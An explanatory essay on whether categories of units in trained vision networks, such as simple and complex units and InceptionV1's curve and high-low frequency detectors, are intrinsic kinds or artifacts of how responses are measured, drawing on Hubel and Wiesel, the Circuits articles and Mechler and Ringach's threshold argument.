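# Whether the categories of units in trained vision networks are real kinds or classes defined by activity

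## What a unit is, and what "simple" and "complex" mean

A vision network is a computer program that turns an image, stored as a grid of numbers, into an answer such as "dog" or "bicycle". It does this through several layers of small computing elements called units. Engineers don't specify what each unit should do. Instead, a training algorithm gradually adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its answers are right. To learn what a unit in the trained network does, researchers usually show the network many images and note which ones produce the unit's strongest output. They have used these results to sort units into types, such as simple units, complex units, curve detectors and object detectors. They disagree about whether these types reflect how the network is built and works, or only how units scored on a chosen test.

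"Simple" and "complex" are the oldest of these labels. Neuroscientists coined them for cells in the cat's brain. Unlike most later labels, they have explicit tests and worked-out models.

### Units, channels and weights

A unit outputs one number for a given image. It multiplies each input by a weight set in training, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation. A fixed function, the nonlinearity, converts the pre-activation into the activation, which goes on to the next layer. Many vision networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums. AlexNet, which made this approach famous in 2012, has eight layers and 60 million weights and biases, according to *Analyzing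 biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018).

AlexNet is a convolutional network. In such a network, as Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, explains, a small grid of weights (a filter) slides over the whole image, and its outputs form a map with one value for each position. All the units in one map make up a channel. For an image x, the unit at position p in a channel computes

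a(p) = ReLU( b + Σ w(u) · x(p + u) ),

where u runs over a small patch around p. The weights w and the bias b do not depend on p, because every unit in the channel uses the same ones. Suppose the whole image moves by a distance d. Every activation in the channel then moves by d as well, so that the new activation at p equals the old one at p − d. Mathematicians call this property shift equivariance. It holds exactly only away from the image's borders, and in a layer that skips positions it holds only for shifts of whole steps.

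A unit at a fixed position is phase-invariant if its output stays the same whatever the phase, meaning the position of a pattern's stripes within the unit's patch. For example, a filter with a column of positive weights between two columns of negative ones might be applied to vertical light and dark stripes that repeat every eight pixels. When a light stripe lies on the positive column, the unit at p responds strongly. If the pattern moves four pixels to the right, a dark stripe lies there instead, so the weighted sum turns negative and the ReLU outputs zero. The unit four pixels to the right of p now responds strongly. The channel has behaved equivariantly, but the output of each of its units depends heavily on phase.

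Convolution therefore makes every channel equivariant, so equivariance is not evidence that the units in a channel are complex. Pooling can make a unit more tolerant of shifts in the image. In max-pooling, which many convolutional networks apply after the filters, a unit takes the largest activation in a small section of one map, and Lindsay likens the result to a complex cell's response. The tolerance depends on the size of that section, so a pool two pixels wide adds little for stripes that repeat every eight pixels.

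### Hubel and Wiesel's two classes

The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel first distinguished simple from complex cells in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962). They recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetized cats while they shone spots, slits and edges of light on a screen. They mapped each cell's receptive field, the region of the visual field in which light could change the cell's firing. They classified 233 of 303 cells as simple and the other 70 as complex.

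A simple cell met four conditions. Its receptive field divided into separate excitatory and inhibitory regions; the effects of light added up within each region; the two kinds of region opposed each other, so light over the whole field had little effect; and the experimenters could use the map of regions to predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to other shapes. Long parallel borders separated the regions, which made the cell sensitive to orientation. To excite the cell, a slit of light had to have the right angle and position.

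Complex cells failed these conditions. Small spots often had no effect on them or gave mixed responses all over the receptive field, and a map made with spots did not predict the response to a slit or an edge. *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex* (Ringach, 2004) therefore describes them as "defined by exclusion". The members of a class defined this way need not have anything in common, but Hubel and Wiesel reported that complex cells did. Their responses depended on orientation as much as those of simple cells did, and far less on exact position. One complex cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere along a stretch of about 16 degrees of the visual field.

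Hubel and Wiesel thought most fields fell naturally into the two groups, but they avoided a rigid classification because they kept finding new varieties. They had also studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, which left them less certain where the excitatory and inhibitory regions lay. They acknowledged that some of these cells might have proved complex on further study. About half of the simple class was therefore identified with an incomplete version of the test. Individual cells' properties were stable, however. Hubel and Wiesel followed most cells for an hour or two, and a few for up to nine hours, and saw no qualitative change in their fields.

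### Two models of a complex cell

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools input from several simple cells that share an orientation but have fields at staggered positions. An edge of that orientation anywhere in their combined area excites at least one of the simple cells, which then excites the complex cell. For a striped pattern, the staggered positions amount to different phases. Their evidence was indirect. Simple and complex cells responded to similar shapes, and cells with the same orientation lay together in columns of cortex, where they could easily connect. Hubel and Wiesel could not record from a cortical cell and each of its inputs in turn, and they called the scheme tentative. Kunihiko Fukushima adopted the scheme in 1980 for the Neocognitron, a forerunner of convolutional networks built from alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", named after simple and complex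 cells.

The energy model uses only two filters. *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* (Adelson and Bergen, 1985) introduced it to explain how people see movement, with filters that extend over time as well as space. The version for still images keeps only the spatial part. Both filters have the same orientation, stripe width and position. One is symmetric about its centre, like a cosine wave, and the other is antisymmetric, like a sine wave, so their stripes are a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) apart. The model squares each filter's output and adds the squares.

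To see why phase drops out, take a grating, a pattern of parallel bars whose brightness follows cos(kx + φ), where k sets the width of the bars and φ is the phase. A standard identity splits it in two:

cos(kx + φ) = cos φ · cos kx − sin φ · sin kx.

The symmetric filter gives zero for the sin kx part, because the contributions from its left and right halves cancel. Its output is therefore A cos φ, where A is its response to cos kx. The antisymmetric filter gives zero for the cos kx part, and its output is −A sin φ if the two filters are equally strong. Squaring and adding gives

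E = A² cos² φ + A² sin² φ = A².

The output E no longer depends on the phase φ. It still depends on A, which varies with the grating's contrast, orientation and bar width, so it stays tuned to orientation. Swapping light and dark shifts φ by 180 degrees, which does not change E either. If the filters have unequal strengths A and B, E keeps a ripple of amplitude ½(A² − B²) that goes through two cycles for every cycle of the grating.

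Most ReLU networks have no squaring operation, but they can get nearly the same phase invariance by pooling. The activations of four ReLU units with the same orientation and phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees sum to A(|cos φ| + |sin φ|), because each opposite pair sums to one absolute value. The total varies only between A and about 1.41A. A unit in the next layer that gives the four equal positive weights would behave much like a complex cell.

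In *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell*, Hansard and Horaud (2020) argue that the pooling model is too general because it doesn't limit the positions or orientations of the cells that feed the pool. They also argue that the energy model handles features such as curved edges poorly, and that researchers have no agreed way to combine it across orientations and bar widths. In their own model, several filters at a single position stand in for one filter at a range of neighbouring positions, and the model takes the strongest response. At least three arrangements can therefore produce tolerance to small shifts, and a test of tolerance alone will not distinguish them.

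### The modulation ratio

Applying Hubel and Wiesel's conditions takes judgement. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial frequency selectivity of cells in macaque visual cortex*, wanted a numerical measure, partly because they distrusted the habit of illustrating two types with one good example of each, since examples from the two ends of a continuum also look very different. They drifted a grating across each cell's receptive field and measured the cell's mean response, F0, and the amplitude of the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle of the grating, F1. The modulation ratio is F1/F0. By convention, a cell is simple if its ratio is above 1 and complex if it is below 1. If φ is the grating's phase, a cell that fires in proportion to cos φ when cos φ is positive, and is silent otherwise, has a ratio of π/2, or about 1.57.

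For a unit in a network that takes still images, the experimenter replaces the drift with steps. First comes a search for the orientation and bar width that give the largest activation. The experimenter then holds these fixed, presents the grating at N evenly spaced phases φ₁ … φ_N, and records the activations r₁ … r_N. From these,

F0 = (1/N) Σ rⱼ  and  F1 = (2/N) √[ (Σ rⱼ cos φⱼ)² + (Σ rⱼ sin φⱼ)² ].

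Since ReLU activations are never negative, the ratio lies between 0 and 2 for any unit that responds. The table gives the ratio for four idealized units, calculated at eight phases with A set to 1.

| Unit | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° | F1/F0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, then ReLU | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.66 |
| Energy model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
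| Sum of four ReLU units | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| One filter with a bias of 2, then ReLU | 3 | 2.71 | 2 | 1.29 | 1 | 1.29 | 2 | 2.71 | 0.5 |

The single filter scores 1.66 instead of 1.57 only because eight steps sample the cycle coarsely; with sixteen steps, it scores 1.59. The output of the sum of four ReLU units varies by 41 per cent, but the sum scores zero because F1 measures only variation that repeats once per cycle.

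The filter with a large bias has exactly the weights of a simple unit, and its output triples between the worst phase and the best, but the bias raises the mean so much that the ratio falls below 1 and the unit counts as complex. De Valois and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting each cell's activity when no pattern was shown. Subtracting this unit's output of 2 for a blank image likewise reduces the mean to zero, so the ratio grows without limit and the unit counts as simple.

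Modellers have applied the ratio to artificial units for years. In *Response of the SFA units with respect to phase and orientation*, Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) computed it for 50 units from one simulation of slow feature analysis, a method that learns outputs that change slowly over time. The ratio was below 1 for 45 of them, and the researchers noted that a physiologist would have classified those units as complex. This classification is based only on the ratio, so it doesn't show whether the 45 units have anything else in common.

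### What would make a class a real kind

Neuroscientists sort cortical neurons by the genes they express and the shape of their branches as well as by their responses, so they can check whether a class drawn from responses matches one drawn from anatomy. Units in a network have no genes or branches to compare. Those in one layer usually share the same nonlinearity and differ only in their weights and connections, so any real kind of unit must be a kind of weight pattern, of wiring, or of role in the network's computation.

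An intrinsic kind is a class whose members share something in their weights, connections or role that explains their responses and would also group them under other tests. An activity-defined class is a set of units whose measured responses meet a chosen criterion, whatever the reason. Any criterion yields an activity-defined class, so the question is which of these classes, if any, are also intrinsic kinds.

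The philosopher Richard Boyd supplied a usable standard by defining a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because a common cause keeps them together. Biological species are the usual example. Tigers share stripes, teeth and habits because they share ancestors and breed with one another. No single property is required of every member, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and the borders of a kind may blur. The common cause also makes the kind useful, because a zoologist who has studied some tigers can reasonably expect the same of others.

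Complex units could meet this standard. Suppose that many units with low modulation ratios pool filters of one orientation at several phases. That wiring would explain the low ratios. It should also produce about equal responses to a light bar and a dark bar in the same place, and a receptive field wider than that of any one input. These properties would then cluster because of the wiring. The filter with a large bias has the low ratio but not the other properties. If most units with ratios below 1 were like that filter, or if they reached their scores by many unrelated routes, "complex" would name only a range of scores. Boyd's standard leaves some room for choice, because someone must decide how alike two arrangements have to be to count as the same cause. For example, a unit that pools two phases and a unit that pools eight might or might not qualify.

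The question is unusually testable in artificial networks. Barrett and colleagues point out that experimenters can read every weight, record every unit's response to any image, and silence units one at a time to see what changes, none of which is possible on that scale in a brain. The answer also affects what a theory should explain. Ringach points out that if the classes in cortex are distinct, it makes sense to explain simple cells first and build complex cells out of them, but if cells lie along a continuum, a theory has to explain the spread of properties across the whole population.

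Researchers have taken three views on whether these categories are real. The first is that feature families (groups of units that seem to detect variants of one pattern, such as curves at different orientations) are real components of a network, which anyone can find again in the weights. The second is that the classes come from the way experimenters measure responses. Some neuroscientists argue, for instance, that a threshold on a cell's output is enough to split a continuous population into simple and complex cells. The third is that single units are the wrong thing to classify, because the properties that matter belong to patterns of activity across many units. The three views differ on five points: whether a unit keeps its label under a different measure, whether units form separate groups or a continuum, whether the classes appear without training and recur across networks, whether the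 classes match the weights, and whether they matter to the network's output.

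## The view that feature families are real

The case for this view comes mainly from the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Chris Olah and others at OpenAI began publishing in the online journal Distill in March 2020. The first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), makes three claims. The first is that networks consist of features, each of which tracks some property of the image that a person could describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, small parts of the network in which a person can see how one feature is computed from others. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and his colleagues called these claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly, citing the precedent of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about living cells in 1839. Biologists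 still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues allow a feature to be a pattern of activity across many units, but most of their examples are single units. When they wrote, some researchers took it for granted that meaningful units exist, while others suspected that a supposed object detector might respond only to a texture that often accompanies the object.

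### Sorting 1,056 units

The team worked mainly on InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tried to sort all 1,056 units in its first five layers, counting each channel as one unit.

Their evidence included feature visualization, in which a computer starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a unit's activation. They also looked at the photographs that activated the unit most, the earlier units that feed it, and the later units it feeds. The table gives some of the resulting families.

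| Layer | Some of its families |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | complex Gabors, colour contrast with more tolerance |
| conv2d2 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | curves, small circles, triangles, high-low frequency detectors |
| mixed3b | curves, spirals, object boundaries, parted fur |

A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards its border, so a unit whose weights form this pattern responds to an edge or a grating at one orientation.

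The team made modest claims for the catalogue as a whole. They described the families as ad hoc, human-made groupings, meant mainly to help researchers navigate it. They suspected that some were "real", regarded many others as "categories of convenience", and had little confidence in the rest. They gave a few units an entire article but spent only a few minutes on many others. In mixed3b they also found many units that they could not describe neatly, including some that seemed partway to detecting an animal's body part but responded to much else.

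Inspecting units sometimes gave more plausible names than automatic labelling. One method matched a unit with cats, for instance, but the unit seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. However, a name based on the image that activates a unit most may still not describe what the unit does in the network. The team could see how the network built triangle detectors from line detectors, although later layers mostly seemed to use the triangle detectors to detect several edges at once, or together with many other units to detect outlines that bulge outwards. Sorting units by their later use might not produce a triangle family.

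### How a complex Gabor unit works

For the complex Gabors, the team could describe both the pattern of responses and the wiring that produces it. Each of these second-layer units responds to edges of one orientation, and its response depends little on the edge's exact position or which side is dark. They resemble the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described.

The circuit starts with a regularity in the first layer, where Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Suppose that one filter's weighted sum at some position is g. The opposite filter's sum there is −g. If we leave out the biases, the two activations are ReLU(g) and ReLU(−g). An edge with its dark side on the left might make g positive, so that the first unit responds and the second outputs zero. Swapping the dark and light sides reverses the sign of g, so the second unit responds instead.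 A second-layer unit that gives both the same positive weight receives

ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|,

which is the same for either edge.

With only one pair, the unit's response still depends on the grating's position. For a grating at phase φ, g is A cos φ, so |g| drops to zero twice per cycle. A second pair with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle would respond where the first does not, giving a total of A(|cos φ| + |sin φ|), the sum of four ReLU units described earlier. The complex Gabor units do take positive input from several filters of similar orientation, including opposite pairs. The modulation ratio would be zero for one pair or two, because it ignores variation that repeats twice per cycle, but an experimenter can tell the two arrangements apart by reading the weights.

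The connections into the second layer are easy to read because its filters cover only one position, so a single weight links each first-layer channel to each second-layer channel. The team illustrated the wiring with selected units but published every unit's strongest connections so that readers could check for cherry-picking. Hubel and Wiesel had to infer a similar wiring scheme from indirect evidence.

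The same arrangement appears among much more complex units. Olah and colleagues traced two pathways through three layers of InceptionV1, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between the two cases. Units in a later layer then take positive input from both and respond to a head facing either way. The researchers called this pattern "unioning over cases". They had thought the network might instead learn to respond to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, wherever each part lay.

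### Ten curve detectors

The team's fullest study was of ten units in mixed3b, each of which responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation. The study took months, though they had expected it to take a week. Curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than edges, and most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors.

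The team distinguished four claims: that the units are excited by curves themselves, not by something that goes along with curves; that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no other meaningful function; and that together they cover every orientation. Seven lines of evidence bear on these claims, four from the units' responses and three from their connections.

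Feature visualizations of the units always showed curves. The method changes the initial noise only in ways that raise the unit's activation, so the curve must contribute to that activation, whereas a curve in a photograph might just appear alongside whatever the unit responds to. When the team added a reward for variety, the visualizations still showed curves. If the units had been polysemantic, with strong responses to several unrelated things, some of the other things should have appeared. But this method shows only what drives a unit to an extreme, and the unit might behave differently at the ordinary activations that photographs produce.

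As a check, Nick Cammarata took one of the ten units and labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had excited it. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The labels matched the activations well, and the strongest activations came from clear curves. But many of the images that excited the unit most showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To test this, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to the unit, which gives its contribution to the unit's pre-activation. When they visualized these contributions, they saw the curves in the pictures.

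The weaker activations are harder to interpret. The unit was active in only about 11 per cent of cases, usually at a low level. When activations are weighted by size and frequency, images that Cammarata had labelled as curves or imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and their visualizations brought out faint curves in many images where he had seen none. Still, for nearly half of the unit's output, the evidence that it responds to curves depends on the team's own method of finding curves that a person had missed.

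Drawings allowed the researchers to vary one property at a time. A simple drawn curve could raise a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour made little difference, which rules out the units merely detecting colours common in curved objects. Straight edges in a narrow range of orientations excited the units weakly, as expected if the units treat a straight edge as a curve of infinite radius. To test whether any shape with the right orientation would excite the units, the researchers also drew angles and rounded them off in stages. The units responded more strongly as the shapes became rounder. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

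Next the team rotated photographs that excited one of the units. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. This is good evidence that the ten units are variants of one detector rather than detectors for ten sorts of curved object. They do not cover the circle evenly, but units that respond to curves at two orientations partly fill the gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later found more curve detectors in the gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few feature directions.

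The other three lines of evidence concern how the units are connected. The previous layer, mixed3a, contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights links each of them to each detector in mixed3b. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. When the two prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, which explains why a curve facing the opposite way suppresses the unit. The researchers saw no sign of a second cause of activation, but they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for. Their grids are also approximate, because InceptionV1 applies two filters in succession here and the team multiplied their weights together, ignoring the ReLU in between.

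Curve units also share a location in the network. The layer mixed3b has four parallel branches, and in 2021 Voss and colleagues found that all 30 of its curve-related features are in the branch with 5 × 5 filters, according to *Distill*, Dynamically Typed's summary of their article. They suggested that a feedback loop during training draws related features together. But wide filters may simply suit curves better, which would make the shared location weaker evidence for a family.

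Curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces in the next layer, so their name fits their later use better than the triangle detectors' name does. This makes it less likely that "curve detector" merely describes the pictures that excite them.

For the last test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built curve detectors without any training. They used what they had learned about the circuit to write a small program that set the roughly 50,000 weights of a new network. In this network, Gabor filters feed line detectors, and detectors for lines and small curves feed detectors for larger curves. Shown drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-made units responded approximately as InceptionV1's did, but they did not share the trained units' tolerance of different colours and textures. The explanation is therefore enough to produce a detector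 of drawn curves, but it leaves out part of what lets the trained units work on photographs. Two networks can also give similar responses by different steps, so the evidence that InceptionV1 uses these steps still comes from its own weights.

Olah and colleagues concluded that curves excite these units, each at its own orientation, and that anything else that excites them must be rare or have a weaker effect. The evidence supports that conclusion well for these units, which make up less than one per cent of the 1,056, but it doesn't automatically extend to others that look similar. In mixed4a, the next layer, the team found an apparent curve detector that also responded at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The team preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles and admitted that such decisions are partly subjective.

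### A family nobody had predicted

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of units that the researchers had not expected to find. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond when one side of their patch has a high spatial frequency, meaning fine detail such as feathers or print, and the other side has a low one, meaning it is smooth or blurred. The researchers found these units while working systematically through the early layers, and Olah and colleagues say that the units confused them at first. This family is therefore much less open to an objection that a critic could raise about curve detectors, which is that the team found them because they went looking for them. Neuroscientists had already found cells that detect curves in animals, and it is easy to guess why a vision network would need curve detectors.

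Photographs that excited the units often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head or the lattice of a microphone. A line of print on a plain image also excited them, although there was no object's edge there, so the units are not simply boundary detectors. When the researchers drew patterns with fine stripes on one side and coarse stripes on the other and rotated them, each unit responded over a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

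The preference for an angle could have arisen in at least two ways. The units might take their input from earlier units that already have a preferred direction, or they might place two kinds of directionless unit side by side. Schubert and colleagues found the second arrangement in the weights. The most strongly connected earlier units fell into two clusters, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones, and the same two clusters supplied every detector in the family. To check this, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by a sum of a few simple products. If W(c, k, p) is the weight from earlier channel c to detector k at position p within its patch, the approximation is

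W(c, k, p) ≈ H(c) · s(k, p) + L(c) · t(k, p).

Here H(c) and L(c), which cannot be negative, give channel c's share in the two clusters. The numbers s and t, which can be positive or negative, describe where each cluster excites or inhibits detector k.

A factorization into two parts always produces two parts, so the result needed a separate test. The researchers made new striped images, each with a single frequency. The channel combination given by H responded to fine stripes and the one given by L to coarse stripes, and both mostly ignored orientation. In the layouts s and t, one cluster excites a detector wherever the other inhibits it. The family's wiring can therefore be summarized as two clusters and a layout that rotates from one detector to the next. InceptionV1 has a narrow intermediate layer at this point, which may make the clusters look cleaner than they otherwise would, but the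 researchers recovered similar clusters in networks without one.

The family also has an identifiable use. Eight of the twenty mixed3b units most strongly connected to it help detect boundaries. One of these detects vertical boundaries and takes positive input both from units that respond to fine detail on the left and from units that respond to it on the right. It therefore responds whichever side is blurred, much as a complex Gabor unit responds whichever side of an edge is dark.

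This is good evidence against the charge that researchers only find what they look for. The team had no such category in mind, and once they had formed it, the weights, the new images and the connections to later layers all supported it. Schubert and colleagues also found similar units in several other networks. Still, people chose which units to write about, and they would not have written an article about a group that made sense to no one. The method can find unexpected families, but perhaps only those that are simple to describe once someone has noticed them.

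### Families as rotated copies

What would hold a family together? Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found an answer in the symmetry of the weights. Rotating an image by one step has roughly the same effect as passing each curve detector's activation to the next detector round the circle. This is equivariance again, but here it applies to rotations, and engineers had not built it in as they build in equivariance to shifts. Let T be the operation that replaces each unit with the next one in its family. The weights then approximately satisfy

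W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

with the grid of weights turned through the same angle. In other words, the connection between two units depends on the angle between them and not on the orientation of either one.

This rule is stricter than a general impression that some units look alike, and it gives the family something close to the common cause that Boyd's standard requires. Curves occur in photographs at every angle, so training favours the same detector at many angles. Members of other families differ in colour or size, or are mirror images of each other. Some families have a much looser resemblance, such as dog-head detectors for long and short snouts, or versions of one feature for people and for dogs. No simple operation on an image turns one of these into the other. Even some of the stricter families have missing members. The label "family" therefore covers groups with very different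 amounts of shared structure.

To check that they were not fooling themselves, the researchers also trained a new network in which half of the units had to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half had to be unaffected by rotation. They found counterparts in this network of InceptionV1's families for curves, object boundaries, parted fur and divots, which are sharp bumps in an outline. They called this a successful prediction. The design guaranteed rotated copies of something, but not of curves or fur in particular, so finding those features does support the researchers' view. However, the new network was very poor at classifying images because they had made no effort to tune it.

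### The periodic table and the naming of species

Olah and colleagues compared their catalogue with Dmitri Mendeleev's work on the chemical elements. A well-known story, doubted by some historians, holds that he wrote the properties of each element on a card and rearranged the cards until he saw a pattern. Biologists likewise sorted organisms into species before evolution and genetics explained the groups. In both cases, sorting was useful before anyone had a theory to justify it. The team imagined that if the same features form in every network, researchers could one day compile a "periodic table of visual features". But they left open whether their families reflect "fundamental clusters" or only a somewhat arbitrary taxonomy that people find helpful.

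The comparison with chemistry works better within a family than across the catalogue. Mendeleev arranged the elements largely by atomic weight and used the gaps in his table to predict the properties of undiscovered elements. No single quantity orders line detectors, fur detectors and colour units, but orientation orders the curve detectors. Gaps in the set suggested which orientations were missing, and Gorton found curve detectors at those orientations, though they were feature directions rather than single units. Orientation is also continuous, so there could be a curve detector between any two others, whereas there is no element between carbon and nitrogen. There could also be a unit halfway between a line detector and a curve detector.

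Genetics gave biologists a largely independent check on earlier classifications, because naturalists had sorted organisms by visible traits without knowing about genes. The Circuits team used the weights in its sorting, so a later finding that members of a family have similar weights would be weaker confirmation than if the team had sorted the units by their responses alone. Both comparisons also rely on classifications that turned out well, but not all classifications do. Naturalists once classed whales as fish because whales are shaped like fish and live in the sea.

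## The view that the classes come from how responses are measured

A measurement can show a gap between two groups where none exists. In 2002 the neuroscientists Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach argued that this had happened with simple and complex cells.

They targeted one piece of evidence, the two peaks in the distribution of modulation ratios. Physiologists usually compute a cell's ratio from its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other neurons. When they count how many cells have each value, the counts usually peak once on either side of 1. In 1991 Skottun and colleagues showed this for both cats and monkeys, using data from several laboratories. They also found that the ratio sorted cells much as physiologists did when they mapped receptive fields by hand. Some researchers had doubted that two classes were enough. In the 1980s, for instance, Spitzer and Hochstein had described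 intermediate behaviour in many situations. According to Mata and Ringach (2005), in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions and Its Relation to Response*, some of these doubts faded after 1991 because researchers took the two peaks alone as proof of two populations.

### How a threshold makes two peaks

Inputs to a neuron raise or lower its membrane potential, the voltage across its outer membrane. The neuron fires a spike only when this voltage reaches a threshold. Electrodes outside the cell detect spikes but not voltage changes below the threshold. Mechler and Ringach proposed that the input to cells varies smoothly, from the purely simple input that Hubel and Wiesel described to purely complex input, with many cells getting a mixture. The threshold then produces two peaks in the distribution of the cells' spiking responses.

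An idealized cell shows how. As a grating drifts past, let the voltage follow m + a cos φ, where m is its mean rise above the resting level, a is the size of its swing and φ is the phase. Let T be the height of the threshold above rest, and let the firing rate be proportional to any excess over T:

r(φ) = max(0, m + a cos φ − T).

Dividing by a changes F1 and F0 by the same factor, so it leaves their ratio alone. What remains is max(0, cos φ − x), with

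x = (T − m)/a.

The ratio therefore depends only on x, the distance from the mean voltage up to the threshold in units of the swing.

If x is below −1, the voltage stays above the threshold throughout the cycle. The response is then a complete wave with mean |x| and amplitude 1, so

F1/F0 = 1/|x|.

If x lies between −1 and 1, the cell fires only while φ is between −t and t, where t = arccos x. Integrating over that stretch gives

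F0 = (1/2π) ∫ (cos φ − cos t) dφ = (sin t − t cos t)/π,

F1 = (1/π) ∫ (cos φ − cos t) cos φ dφ = (t − sin t cos t)/π,

and therefore

F1/F0 = (t − sin t cos t)/(sin t − t cos t).

This ratio equals 1 at x = −1 and π/2 (about 1.57) at x = 0, and it approaches 2 as x approaches 1. If x is 1 or more, the cell never fires and has no ratio. A ReLU unit obeys the same equations if we treat its pre-activation as the voltage and set T to zero. For example, the filter with a bias of 2 in the earlier table has x = −2 and a ratio of 0.5, which matches the equations. Modellers can therefore compare ratios before and after the nonlinearity in artificial units too. Dähne and colleagues plotted the ratios for both the full and the rectified responses of their units.

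Now take a population of cells spread evenly over x from −3 to 1. The table shows where their ratios fall.

| Modulation ratio | Range of x | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33–0.4 | −3 to −2.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.4–0.6 | −2.5 to −1.67 | 20.8% |
| 0.6–0.8 | −1.67 to −1.25 | 10.4% |
| 0.8–1.0 | −1.25 to −1 | 6.3% |
| 1.0–1.2 | −1 to −0.71 | 7.2% |
| 1.2–1.4 | −0.71 to −0.35 | 9.1% |
| 1.4–1.6 | −0.35 to 0.06 | 10.3% |
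| 1.6–1.8 | 0.06 to 0.51 | 11.3% |
| 1.8–2.0 | 0.51 to 1 | 12.1% |

About 21 per cent of the cells have ratios between 0.4 and 0.6, and 12 per cent have ratios between 1.8 and 2.0, but only 6 per cent have ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. An experimenter who saw only the ratios would find two groups, with the fewest cells around the conventional boundary, even though x has no gap.

The gap falls there because the ratio changes fastest at x = −1, where a cell begins to fall silent for part of each cycle. Raising x by 0.1 raises the ratio by about 0.09 near x = −1, but by only 0.025 near x = −2 and 0.04 near x = 0.5. Cells with x near −1 are therefore spread thinly over a wide range of ratios, while other cells bunch together. Mechler and Ringach compared such a measure to a "nonlinear ruler", with unevenly spaced marks.

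An even spread simplifies the arithmetic, but real populations more often peak in the middle. If x instead follows a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, more cells lie at the boundary than anywhere else. About 19 per cent of the cells then have ratios between 0.4 and 0.6, 10 per cent between 0.9 and 1.1, and 12 per cent between 1.3 and 1.5, so the dip is shallower than with an even spread but still at the boundary.

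A threshold does not always produce two peaks. If every cell in the first example had x between −3 and −1.5, all the ratios would lie between 0.33 and 0.67 and form a single peak. The calculation therefore shows only that a population without a gap can produce two peaks. To find out whether this happens in the cortex, physiologists had to measure the voltage itself.

### Recording below the threshold

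A fine electrode inside a neuron records both its membrane potential and its spikes. Carandini and Ferster (2000), in *Membrane Potential and Firing Rate in Cat Primary Visual Cortex*, had already used this method to show how much the spike threshold increases a cell's selectivity. They measured how far a grating could turn from a cell's preferred orientation before the response fell by half. The average was 38 degrees for the voltage and 23 degrees for the spikes. Cells also seemed much more selective for direction of movement in their spikes than in their voltage, and the threshold increased the difference between simple and complex cells.

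Priebe and colleagues tested Mechler and Ringach's proposal directly in 2004 by computing the modulation ratio from the membrane potential as well as from the spikes. The distribution of ratios had two peaks for spikes but only one for membrane potential. Mata and Ringach took this as confirmation that the two peaks come from the spike threshold.

The idealized cell shows how the same neuron can get different labels from the two recordings. Its voltage ratio is a/m. Suppose T equals a, so x = 1 − m/a. A cell with a voltage ratio of 0.7 then has x = −0.43 and a spike ratio of 1.36, so it counts as complex by its voltage and simple by its spikes. In this example, every cell with a voltage ratio between 0.5 and 1 would get the same two labels.

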